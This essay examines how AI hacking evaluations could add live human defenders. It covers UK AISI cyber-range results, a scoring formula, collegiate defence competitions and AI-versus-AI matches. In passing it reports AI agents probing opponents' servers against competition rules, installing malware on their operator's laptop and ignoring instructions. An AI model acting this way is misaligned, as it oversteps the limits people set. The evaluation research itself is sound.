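# Live human defenders as opponents in tests of AI intrusion ability

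## Why tests of AI intrusion have mostly lacked human defenders

Tests of AI intrusion ability measure how far an AI system can get when someone directs it to break into a computer network. Governments and AI developers run them, often before a model's release, to judge how much the model could help a criminal or a hostile state. The AI system being tested, called an attack agent, plans and carries out an intrusion using software tools. It works inside a cyber range, an isolated copy or simulation of a network built for training or testing, so that it doesn't affect real companies.

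The team names come from older security exercises, which give each role a colour. The red team attacks the network with permission and the blue team defends it. A white cell (some events say white team) sets the rules, referees disputes and keeps score. In a purple-team exercise, the attackers and defenders share information as they go, so the blue team learns which attacks its monitoring missed.

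When evaluators test an AI system, the attack agent takes the red team's place. The blue team's place has mostly stayed empty.

### What a blue team does during an incident

In a hypothetical intrusion, an intruder who already controls an employee's laptop at an engineering firm uses that employee's account to log in to a file server at 02:10. The firm's monitoring software has no record of the account being used at night, so it raises an alert, which joins forty others in a queue for human defenders to review.

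At 02:35 the analyst on duty reaches the alert and begins triage, the quick sorting of alerts into false alarms and cases worth pursuing. She checks whether the employee is travelling, finds no sign of it and marks the alert as serious. Investigation takes the next hour and a half. She wakes a colleague, and together they trace the account's logins back to the laptop and forward to a second server that nobody had suspected. At 04:05 they begin containment by disabling the account and cutting all three machines off from the network. During the morning the team removes the intruder's tools, fixes the weakness that let the intruder in and changes the passwords. Recovery lasts until Thursday, while staff rebuild the machines from clean copies, reconnect them and watch for the intruder's return.

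The analysts did nothing that hindered the intruder until 04:05, when they took away an account, three machines and probably the way back in. The outcome therefore depended on whether the intruder could reach the firm's valuable files in the 115 minutes between the first alert and containment. It also depended on the analyst's judgement, because if she had cut off the laptop at 02:40, she would have acted sooner but left the intruder in control of the second server. The intruder would have had at least until morning if she had mistaken the alert for an employee working late. In a range without a blue team, the software may still raise the alert, but there is no analyst to read it.

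### Automatic grading and the shortage of builders

Evaluators at first left human defenders out for practical reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, often has access to a new model for only a short time before release. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's work, Ghanem (2025) explained that this pushed the institute towards automated tests from the start. The usual format was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player must find and return a string of characters, the "flag", hidden on a vulnerable server. A program can grade each attempt by comparing two strings, which suits an evaluator with hundreds or thousands of attempts to mark.

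The convenience made the tests less realistic. Ghanem pointed out that most such challenges use only Linux servers and put at most a handful of machines on a flat network, where each can reach all the others. False trails are rare. Challenges that model good defensive monitoring are very hard to find, although Ghanem said an agent's ability to avoid getting caught was "probably the first thing" he would want to check.

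Cyber ranges fix some of these faults. They can include several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network and working defensive tools. AISI chose to build its own from virtual machines on dedicated servers. Few suitable ranges were available, because many existing ones trained people in one narrow skill and others dated from the era of an earlier kind of AI. Ghanem suspected that ranges were also scarce because the people able to build realistic ones are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing. Blue teams come from much the same group of people, so human opponents for AI tests are likely to be scarce too.

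For some time, the lack of human defenders did little harm, because evaluators had no reason to hire people to stop an attack agent that could not get through a network that no one was defending. In 2024, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. This reason for leaving out defenders held until the spring of 2026.

### The Last Ones

AISI's first widely reported range was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps in 9 groups, so an agent that stops halfway still earns a partial score. AISI estimated that a human professional would take 20 hours to complete the whole route.

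Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic, was the first to finish the range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Scores were still climbing when the attempts reached their limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write), so a larger budget would probably have raised them. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial-control range.

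The range AISI used in its April test had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. An agent that set off many alerts could therefore score as well as a stealthy one, and the scoring may even have favoured it if it was faster. A high score on The Last Ones is good evidence that a model can find and link the steps of an attack, but it is no evidence of whether the model can avoid detection. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it planned new ones with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

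### Zero Energy

AISI carried out part of that plan on 1 December 2026, when it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range to date. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as threat-modelled, meaning the designers worked out in advance who might attack and how, and chose protections to match. This time they planted no route, so an agent had to find a weakness they had not put there on purpose. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the range took five months to build; the security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

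AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that three OpenAI models attempted the Zero Energy range with no human help and with their cyber safeguards (the training and filters that normally make a model refuse such work) switched off. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
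|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, which headlines compared with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one. How the models worked is more informative than the record time. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen any of this behaviour in its ranges before.

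A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Their 12 successes in 12 attempts are therefore good evidence that they can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. This makes Zero Energy more like its predecessors than its designers wanted, since Ghanem had said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed initial access. According to Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, the institute intends to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test entry from outside separately from work after the first foothold.

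The larger limit was in the test's design, because Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch and respond. Thesis9 reports that AISI itself says the test cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

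AISI asks readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That seems fair for skill, since more time or better prompting might bring out more. But the success rate is better read as a ceiling on how often the models would succeed if this network were defended, because competent defenders could hardly have made the attack easier. The median solve took 15.4 hours, and on a monitored network each hour would give analysts another chance to notice the attack. It is unknown how many of the twelve runs would have survived such monitoring.

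Stealth may not have improved along with the models' other intrusion skills. The AI security company Irregular tested two of the same models on short, separate tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the skill of escaping detection, the scores were 52% and 51%. The models were nearly equal on evasion even though Astra solved Zero Energy on every attempt and Sol never did. Short tasks don't reliably predict how a model would do in a night-long contest with a trained analyst, so the comparison is only suggestive. Irregular also saw no successful attack on its fully hardened targets, which seems at odds with AISI's result. The two organisations used different targets, and the extra access in Zero Energy may explain some of the difference.

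### The call for active defenders

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, had found the same gap in a different way six months earlier. It first gave novices and technically trained users eight hours to solve capture-the-flag challenges with the help of August 2025 chatbots, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool through which a model can write and run programs. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models and prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

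Tests of AI intrusion ability can go from nearly impossible to trivial within a year, after which they measure little. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that capture-the-flag challenges may be close to saturation, the point at which every strong model gets full marks, and that ranges of passive, vulnerable machines might soon follow. They wrote that relevant assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Their second reason was that AI may be strengthening defenders as well as attackers, and a test with only an attacker doesn't measure the effect on defenders.

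They warned that assessments with live defenders are much more complex and expensive to construct, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. For a scientist, this dependence on skill is the harder problem. A range can be in the same state for every model tested, but two blue teams may differ so much that a weaker model beats one and a stronger model loses to the other.

AISI's Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours. Given the median of 15.4 hours and the fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes, the twelve runs must have totalled more than 120 hours, so some of them ran at the same time on separate copies of the network. Evaluators can routinely copy a network but not a blue team, which would have to split its attention between simultaneous attacks or face them one after another through several nights. Either way, the test would take up skilled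 people's time. Evaluators can avoid some of this by using software as the defender, including AI agents, but then they learn how an attack agent fares against that software rather than against people.

The alternative is live opposition, meaning defence by people who watch the network and respond during the attack. This excludes experts who strengthen a network beforehand and then leave, as Zero Energy's designers did, and analysts who read the logs once the attack is over. It also excludes automated controls when nobody acts on their alerts. The analyst in the invented case meets the definition from 02:35, when she opens the alert, even though her work doesn't affect the intruder until 04:05.

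## What a contest between an AI attacker and human defenders measures

A match is a contest between one attacker and one blue team on one network. An attacker's record means little unless one knows who the opponents were.

### The measured quantity

What a series of matches estimates is the chance that a given attacker reaches its objective within a set time, on a given network and under given rules, averaged over a stated population of blue teams. For a population of k teams, the formula is:

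S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the attacker reaches the objective in time when team i defends, and wᵢ is the weight of team i in the population, with the weights adding up to 1. Each pᵢ is a probability because the same agent may beat a team in one contest and lose to it in another.

Every condition in the definition can change S. The attacker includes the model, the software through which it acts, its instructions, its token budget and whether its safeguards are on. The objective has to be something a referee can check, such as copying a particular file. Extra time can only help the agent in an undefended run, but in a match it also helps the blue team. The network includes its monitoring tools, since analysts can't respond to an alert that no software raises. The rules of engagement, the written limits on what each side may do, matter most when they are extreme.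 A blue team that may disconnect the whole company for the length of the match will never lose, but few real firms could afford that defence.

The population of defenders is the easiest part to leave out. Hospital security teams in one country and finalists in a national competition are both usable populations, but the same agent would probably score very differently against them. Organisers who invite whichever teams are free can still calculate an average score, but they can't say which population it describes.

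Even a well-defined average doesn't show how much results vary between teams. S is 50% both when every team has an even chance of winning and when half the teams always win and half always lose. An attacker who can choose targets would do much better in the second case by seeking out the teams that always lose, so evaluators should publish each team's results as well as S.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent wins 12 of 12 undefended runs, 9 of 12 matches against novice teams and 3 of 12 against expert teams, all on the same network with the same time limit. Twelve matches give only a rough estimate, but this example treats the observed rates of 100%, 75% and 25% as the true ones.

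The agent's ability is better described by the whole set of results, one for each level of opposition, than by any one of these numbers. If 80% of the firms that matter to an evaluator have novice teams and 20% have expert ones, S is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent's S is 35%.

The 100% success rate would justify precautions by the developer before release and a warning to firms with unmonitored networks, but not a forecast for a bank with analysts on duty all night. The 75% rate would be useful to a small firm considering hiring inexperienced analysts, who could expect to stop about one such attack in four.

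The 25% success rate is partly reassuring for a single attack on a single well-staffed organisation, but an agent can attack many organisations. If it attacked ten with equally good teams, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The 50-point gap between novices and experts is also useful as an estimate of how much expertise helps against this agent.

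### Testing attackers, training defenders and testing products

Organisers can use the same kind of match to test an attacker, train defenders or test a security product. To test attackers, they change the agent and keep the network, the rules and the population of teams the same. In training, instructors may pause the attack to explain it, or hold the attacker back so that a struggling team still has something to do. These changes help defenders learn, but they mean the attacker's win rate is no longer a measure of its ability.

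A product test compares similar teams, with and without the product, against the same attacker. If a vendor reports that its customers stopped an agent in 10 of 12 matches, readers can't tell how much the product helped until someone runs the matches without it.

Competitions usually measure the defenders. Anthropic, in a post on using competitions to evaluate models, describes the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams defend vulnerable networks against live attackers and the scores compare the teams. To compare attackers instead, organisers would have to send different attackers against similar teams.

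What the contest measures also depends on whether the attacker is an autonomous agent, which receives a goal and works alone, or a person who directs agents. A human operator can choose between routes, notice a dead end or pause for a day to avoid detection. A win then reflects the abilities of both the operator and the agents, and S depends on which operators took part.

It is not always clear whether an agent is acting autonomously or under human direction. In the capture-the-flag tests by Sperisen and colleagues, people gave the agent only minimal help, to get around processes that had hung. On an undefended machine, such help adds no security skill. But against a blue team, a connection may have frozen because the defenders cut it, and a person who tells the agent to try another route has made a tactical decision. Evaluators should therefore record every human intervention and report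 autonomous and directed matches separately. Both are worth measuring because criminals can use whichever works better.

### The argument for live opposition

The argument for using human defenders rests on four premises:

1. Undefended tests are saturated.
2. The outcome of a real intrusion depends on detection and response.
3. People detect and respond in ways that substitutes do not reproduce.
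4. The information from matches is worth its noise and cost.

Zero Energy is the best evidence of saturation. According to Thesis9, AISI meant the range to stay challenging for some time, and models solved it on its first use. A critic could reply that undefended ranges are saturated only for the strongest models and still separate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 of 32, then stalled. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI could also build a harder undefended range.

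The premise holds in a narrower form. For the most capable models, a new range may take months to build and be useful for only one model release. A harder network without defenders would also not measure evasion, and GPT-6 Astra scored only about half marks on Irregular's evasion tasks.

The importance of detection and response is harder to dispute, but many organisations have nobody on duty at night, and the undefended result is a better forecast for them. Evaluators can account for this by adding firms without a team to the formula as a group whose p is the undefended rate. In the invented example, S would be 82.5% if half of all firms had no team, 40% had novices and 10% had experts.

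Speed is a further difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was about a third of GPT-6 Astra's. If the median fell by the same proportion twice more, it would be about two hours, roughly the time the analysts in the earlier invented incident needed to contain their intruder. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if attacks did become that short, human defenders would often respond too late.

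Defenders who lose the first contest may still make the next attack harder by cleaning up thoroughly. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. They infer that agents may be able to quickly exploit systems where defenders have not fully resolved an earlier incident.

Sceptics can also question whether human defenders are so hard to replace. Much of a blue team's work consists of a few actions, such as disabling an account or isolating a machine, that software can also perform. Software may not reproduce human judgement about when to act, though. An analyst may wait to learn how far an intruder has got, or dismiss a real alert because she is tired. It is uncertain whether such behaviour changes which AI agent ranks higher. Evaluators could find out by running the same agents against people and against software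 on one network and comparing the rankings. If the rankings agreed, they could use software for most tests and people for occasional checks. As firms use AI for more of their defence, a purely human team may become the less realistic opponent.

The remaining problems are cost and how quickly results go out of date. AISI put the price of a full run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so nearly all the extra expense of a contest would be people's time. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the one on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. If a contest took three months to organise, the model it tested could be superseded by the time the results came out.

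This is probably the most serious objection to live opposition, but the results would keep some of their value for a while. AISI found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. A contest result for a closed model released several months ago is therefore also a forecast of what open models may soon let anyone do without safeguards.

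The forecast would be shaky because AISI measured the gap on undefended tests, and two models that score the same on those tests may differ in how often a blue team catches them. AISI also warns that the figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Findings about the defenders might stay useful for longer. For example, if most teams lost because nobody read the first alert, that would be worth knowing whichever model had attacked them.

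### OpenAI's Critical rating and the decisions still open

Whether a match is worth running depends on whether the result would change anyone's decisions. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example because the company has already made some of the decisions that such a test might inform.

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The top level for cybersecurity is Critical. According to a September 2026 OpenAI post, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which mentions live defenders. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them (ways of using a flaw to break in), at every level of severity and without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry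 out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical classification for cybersecurity because, OpenAI reported, it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets on its own. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and built working exploits. A model can do this kind of research on a copy of the software, with no opponent present.

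The distinction between autonomous and directed agents also matters here. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes the ability as working "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than "without human intervention", because it allows a person to guide some of the steps.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. It concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to Thesis9, AISI says its results support the rating, particularly the condition about new end-to-end attacks. Those results came from the undefended Zero Energy range. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's conditions and still lose most of its matches against expert teams.

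A live result would be unlikely to change the rating, because an agent that analysts caught every time could still find flaws and build exploits. The result would also have little bearing on OpenAI's internal precautions. For GPT-6 Astra, these already include encrypted copies of the model and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work.

Decisions about access are more open, because a contest result would show more clearly what is at stake but wouldn't settle the policy. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber capabilities. According to Thesis9, OpenAI gives only approved users of its Daybreak programme a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer security requests, and it monitors how they use it. If ordinary blue teams stopped the agent in 11 of 12 matches, OpenAI would have a better case for approving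 more users. If they lost 11 of 12, OpenAI would have reason to vet users more strictly, but also to get the model to defenders sooner.

Matches could also distinguish between models that share the top rating. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, OpenAI's highest level, although the newer model was much faster on Zero Energy. A model that was also much harder to catch would get the same rating.

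Organisations that defend networks may have the most to learn from these contests. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. They must then decide how to divide their budgets between a stronger network, analysts on the night shift and faster containment. Tests without human defenders mainly help them judge the value of a stronger network. Evaluators could study the other two options by running matches with and without night staff, or by comparing teams that may disable an account at once with teams that must first get a manager's approval. Staffing decisions last for years, so an organisation would want results for several successive models before relying on them.

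## Collegiate and attack-defence competitions as templates

Student competitions are already close to the matches an evaluator would need. Organisers give each team a copy of the same network, send in live attackers, keep score and find new defenders every year. AI agents have taken part since 2025, so there is some evidence of how well these events would work as tests.

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), an annual American contest, student teams only defend, and the same red team of professionals attacks them all. In attack-defence capture-the-flag contests, every team attacks its rivals while protecting its own machines, so there is no separate red team.

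### How the collegiate competition works

A group of organisers called the black team builds the network and copies it for each blue team. According to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*, all blue teams start from the same configuration, typically an even mix of Linux and Windows machines. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for the 2026 season, a blue team has up to eight members, including at most two graduate students. Their coach may not help them once play begins, even overnight between competition days.

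The students take over a network they didn't build, as if a company had just hired them to run it. The network has weaknesses, and in the opening minutes the students change passwords and close the most obvious holes while the red team tries to get in. Automated checks test at intervals whether email, websites and other services still work. The organisers also send injects, which are tasks a business might give its technical staff, such as setting up a new service or writing a security policy. Volunteers play customers and employees.

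When the attackers succeed, the blue team loses points, though it can win some back with an accurate incident report. A team that has wrecked a server can ask the black team to restore it. NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), the handbook for the Northeast regional, sets a point penalty that rises with each request. According to NECCDL's *Regional Awards Ceremony* (2026), the organisers' closing slides, teams at that event asked 27 times for a restored server or related troubleshooting. These resets would complicate a test of attackers, because restoring a server also removes any foothold the attacker had on it.

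The Northeast contest ran for six hours on Friday and five on Saturday. On Sunday, the red team explained its attacks. Regional winners go on to a national final.

CCDC is an attractive model for AI tests because its blue teams have to keep the business running. A blue team that disconnects its whole network loses the points for working services and probably fails most of its injects, so organisers don't need a separate rule for every unrealistic defence.

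### Attack-defence contests and puzzle contests

Most hacking competitions are puzzle contests, also called jeopardy-style contests, with no defender. Teams solve capture-the-flag challenges like the ones AISI first used, which makes comparisons simple. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports on a November 2025 contest in which the training company Hack The Box gave AI-augmented and human-only teams the same 36 challenges. The best AI-augmented teams worked three to four times faster, but only a human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32. A puzzle contest can't show whether that speed would help or hurt against a blue team.

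Hack The Box also runs a small attack-defence format called Cyber Mayhem. Two teams receive identical vulnerable machines. Each team has an administrator's login for its own machine but only the network address of its opponent's. For 15 minutes, each team looks for weaknesses in its own machine, repairs them, and tries to exploit them on the opponent's machine before the opponent repairs them. Teams score by capturing flags, one for ordinary user access and a more valuable one for full control. The platform also checks that each machine's services still work, and a team loses points if its repairs break them.

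Bigger contests use the same principle with more opponents. The 2025 final at DEF CON, a hacker convention, had 12 teams. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) describes the event as widely considered the most prestigious of its kind. A finalist told Georgia Tech that, unlike puzzle contests, the format rewards good infrastructure and tooling. A team with eleven opponents needs software that can repeat a successful attack against each of them, a task that suits AI agents.

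The attack-defence format is a weaker model of live opposition than CCDC because players divide their attention between attack and defence, and much of their defence consists of repairing software. A team that fixes its machine without looking for the intruder does much the same job as the experts who hardened Zero Energy before the attack, only faster. There may also be fewer such contests to borrow from. iCTF, an academic contest that began in 2001, traditionally used the attack-defence format but has been jeopardy-style since its relaunch in 2023, according to Shellphish's *iCTF 2026 Slides* (2026).

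### The 2026 Western Regional

Both attackers and defenders used AI agents at CCDC's Western Regional on 27 and 28 March 2026. The most detailed account is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), by a red-team member who is a locksmith by trade and writes under the name Qweary. It describes using Swarnam, a "swarm" of specialised Claude agents that divide the work of an intrusion under one coordinating agent. Qweary had built Swarnam about three weeks earlier and published it as open-source software, so the main evidence of how well it worked comes from its developer.

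Eight of the nine blue teams came from universities. Two Anthropic research fellows fielded the ninth, which consisted entirely of 30 to 40 Claude agents. Anthropic also gave each student team $100 worth of Claude use, so those teams were not purely human. One of the fellows told the host university that they compared the performance of humans, humans helped by AI, and the model itself (Cal Poly Pomona, 2026).

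The AI team came fifth. It kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. Qweary believes it completed more injects than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of its responses nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete. The AI team also had less to protect, because it couldn't connect to the cameras, thermal printers and industrial control panels that the students had to defend. On the second day, attackers kept setting off the students' control panels, and some students unplugged theirs and accepted the loss of points. Fifth place is therefore only a rough measure of Claude's defensive ability, and the exemptions probably helped the AI team.

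The AI team caused some of its own trouble. On the second day it printed a letter to the red team, signed by Claude, which claimed among other things to have found the server the attackers were using to control their access. The attackers replied that the address was wrong and suggested that the agents look more closely at their own services and files. Just afterwards, another attacker took down the team's router. When the router came back, the agents started to restore their services and then began shutting them off again, apparently because they believed the attackers had tampered with them. They eventually corrected the mistake, but many services were slow to recover. Qweary attributes the shutdowns to the message. That is plausible, but the router failed at almost the same moment, so nobody can tell how the agents would have reacted to the message alone.

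The agents also scanned and probed the red team's servers. The national rules call for immediate disqualification of any team that takes offensive action outside its assigned network, though the Western Regional may have had local variations. The organisers there talked to the AI team about the rules, and it still finished with a ranking. If a student team would have been disqualified for the same act, the AI team and the students did not compete under quite the same conditions.

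#### Four attackers with the swarm and four without

Eight of the attackers were student volunteers. Four used Swarnam and four did not, which Qweary calls "an organic comparison group". Qweary found the difference in output "immense" and says everyone who used or watched the swarm agreed. This was the closest the event came to testing AI's ability to attack, but the comparison was not controlled.

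Qweary describes no random assignment of students to the two groups. If the keener or more experienced students chose the swarm, they might have outperformed the others even without it. The swarm's author also set up its users' machines and taught them the workflow in person. Students in the other group might have improved with that much personal help, even without AI.

The two groups weren't separate, either. Every attacker could hit every blue team, and Qweary passed on stolen access to colleagues and finished attacks they had started, so a student without the swarm could still benefit from it. This would understate the swarm's advantage, while the coaching would overstate it, and there is no way to work out the net effect afterwards.

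The four users also lacked a consistent tool. Anthropic had planned to log the agents' activity through a proxy, an intermediate server, but the connection worked badly for much of the first day. The organisers then handed out direct access keys while they fixed it. With those keys, the swarm didn't automatically load its instruction files, and at one point an instance refused all attack work until Qweary restarted it. Some students resorted to less effective actions or personal accounts, so part of what they did is presumably missing from the logs.

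The swarm's effect is also hard to measure. Qweary submitted more than 30 reports of successful attacks on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 per event before the swarm existed. The organisers then asked the red team to report only findings that were new, creative or particularly serious, which limited any later difference in report counts between the groups. Earlier events are also an imperfect comparison, because this network had nearly twice as many scored services as earlier invitationals and Qweary had another season of practice. It is reasonable to believe that the swarm helped its author a lot, but how much it would help another attacker is unknown.

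### The 2026 national final

The national final followed on 24 and 25 April. Ten student teams remotely defended networks hosted in San Antonio, and Anthropic again entered an all-AI team. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, follows seven veteran attackers who worked from a hotel suite in Las Vegas. The AI team used up to 32 agents and came seventh of 11. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) reports that the winning students had prepared by entering several other competitions, including another national final, which they also won.

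Seventh place shows that Claude, as Anthropic had set it up in April 2026, could defend a network about as well as a middling finalist, with little help from people. It is not evidence of how well Claude attacks. The comparison with the student teams is also imperfect, because the AI team faced different attackers. Two veterans, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked it while their colleagues attacked the students, and a different pair might have changed the AI team's ranking by several places.

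The evidence about AI attackers is mostly anecdotal. Cowen and Anderson relied on Claude Code so heavily that they sometimes left the suite while it kept working. During one lunch run, an agent noticed that a blue team had installed new software, found the default password, broke into the machine and shared the password with the other agents. A static range would not have required this fast, useful response to a defender's move. But an agent belonging to Dan Borges, another veteran, installed the red team's malware on Borges's own laptop to see what it did.

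Cowen and Anderson restricted their agents to particular tasks and watched for serious mistakes, so these were directed attacks. The Star concludes that AI systems can't yet match experienced professionals. The ranking somewhat supports that view for defence, but the final didn't test it for attack because no agent attacked a blue team on its own. In any case, the GPT-6.2 Astra results on Zero Energy, seven months later, came from far stronger models.

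One match is better documented because people on both sides described it. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, Qweary (2026) describes being one of four attackers assigned to the University of Texas at San Antonio team, which finished sixth. Within 15 minutes of the start, the attackers controlled the system that manages the network's accounts. The students disrupted that access more than once on the first day, and by the second they had built firewalls that frustrated several experienced attackers. They were the first team to find malicious software that the red team had planted on every network, and they removed it before the red team triggered it. Nearly everything on the other teams' networks then failed.

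The students missed a good deal as well. Qweary had planted backdoors on eight of their Linux machines, and all survived until the end. The attacker's account fits the team captain's assessment in UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) that they had "strong layers in some places and thin coverage in others" and needed to work on network-level monitoring.

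The match also produced some evidence about stealth. The swarm failed to erase its command history despite repeated instructions to do so, and Qweary noticed only by watching the screen. Logs of the team's activity showed a long series of badly formed, slightly different requests. A watchful defender might have caught an unsupervised version of this attacker sooner. It is less clear that the San Antonio students would have, because they were recording so much traffic that the attackers doubted the students could use it.

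Two other features limit what the match shows about the underlying model. The agents' safeguards were on, unlike in AISI's tests, and several attackers met refusals, especially when they tried to attack a simulated water-treatment plant. Qweary also used data from the first day to revise the swarm's instructions overnight, so the students faced a somewhat different attacker on the second day.

### Twenty-three matches between AI teams

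The attack-defence format has produced cleaner numbers, but without human defenders. In October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity AI* on 23 Cyber Mayhem matches, or "battlegrounds", between AI teams. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now long out of date. Each team ran one attacking and one defending agent at the same time, giving 46 attempts each at attack and defence.

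The researchers wanted to know whether AI was better at attack or defence. For attack, they counted initial access, meaning that the agent could run commands or open a logged-in session on the opponent's machine. For defence, they used three definitions of success, each stricter than the last.

| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: repaired at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
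| Defence: also kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: also had no intruder at any time | 7 | 15.2% |

Under the loosest definition, defence looks almost twice as successful as attack, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). The advantage disappears once the defender must also keep its services running. Agents often damaged their own machines while repairing them, for example by changing remote-login settings unrelated to the weakness. Under both stricter definitions, defence did slightly worse than attack, but the differences were not statistically significant.

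Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity and as a challenge to the claim that AI favours attackers, but 46 attempts are too few to establish near-parity. Under the middle definition, the data are compatible with a range from a 14-point advantage for defence to a 22-point advantage for attack. The tasks were also unequal, because the defending agent had an administrator's password while the attacking agent started with only an address. Human operators had to redirect the agents, so neither side was fully autonomous.

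The individual match results are a stronger argument against the loosest definition. Opponents got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had repaired something (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had repaired nothing (24%), so teams that made repairs were, if anything, breached slightly more often. Some of the repairs may have come after the break-in, and a weakness that defenders can find easily is also easy for attackers to find. Still, counting repairs doesn't measure whether a defence worked. An evaluator who counted alerts handled or accounts disabled by a human blue team could make the same mistake.

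Winning wasn't a good measure of attacking skill either. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In 10 of the 11 that had a winner, the two teams had captured equally valuable flags or none, and the team whose services had stayed up longer won. Only one agent in the study gained full control of an opponent's machine. Fifteen minutes was probably too short for many of the longer attacks.

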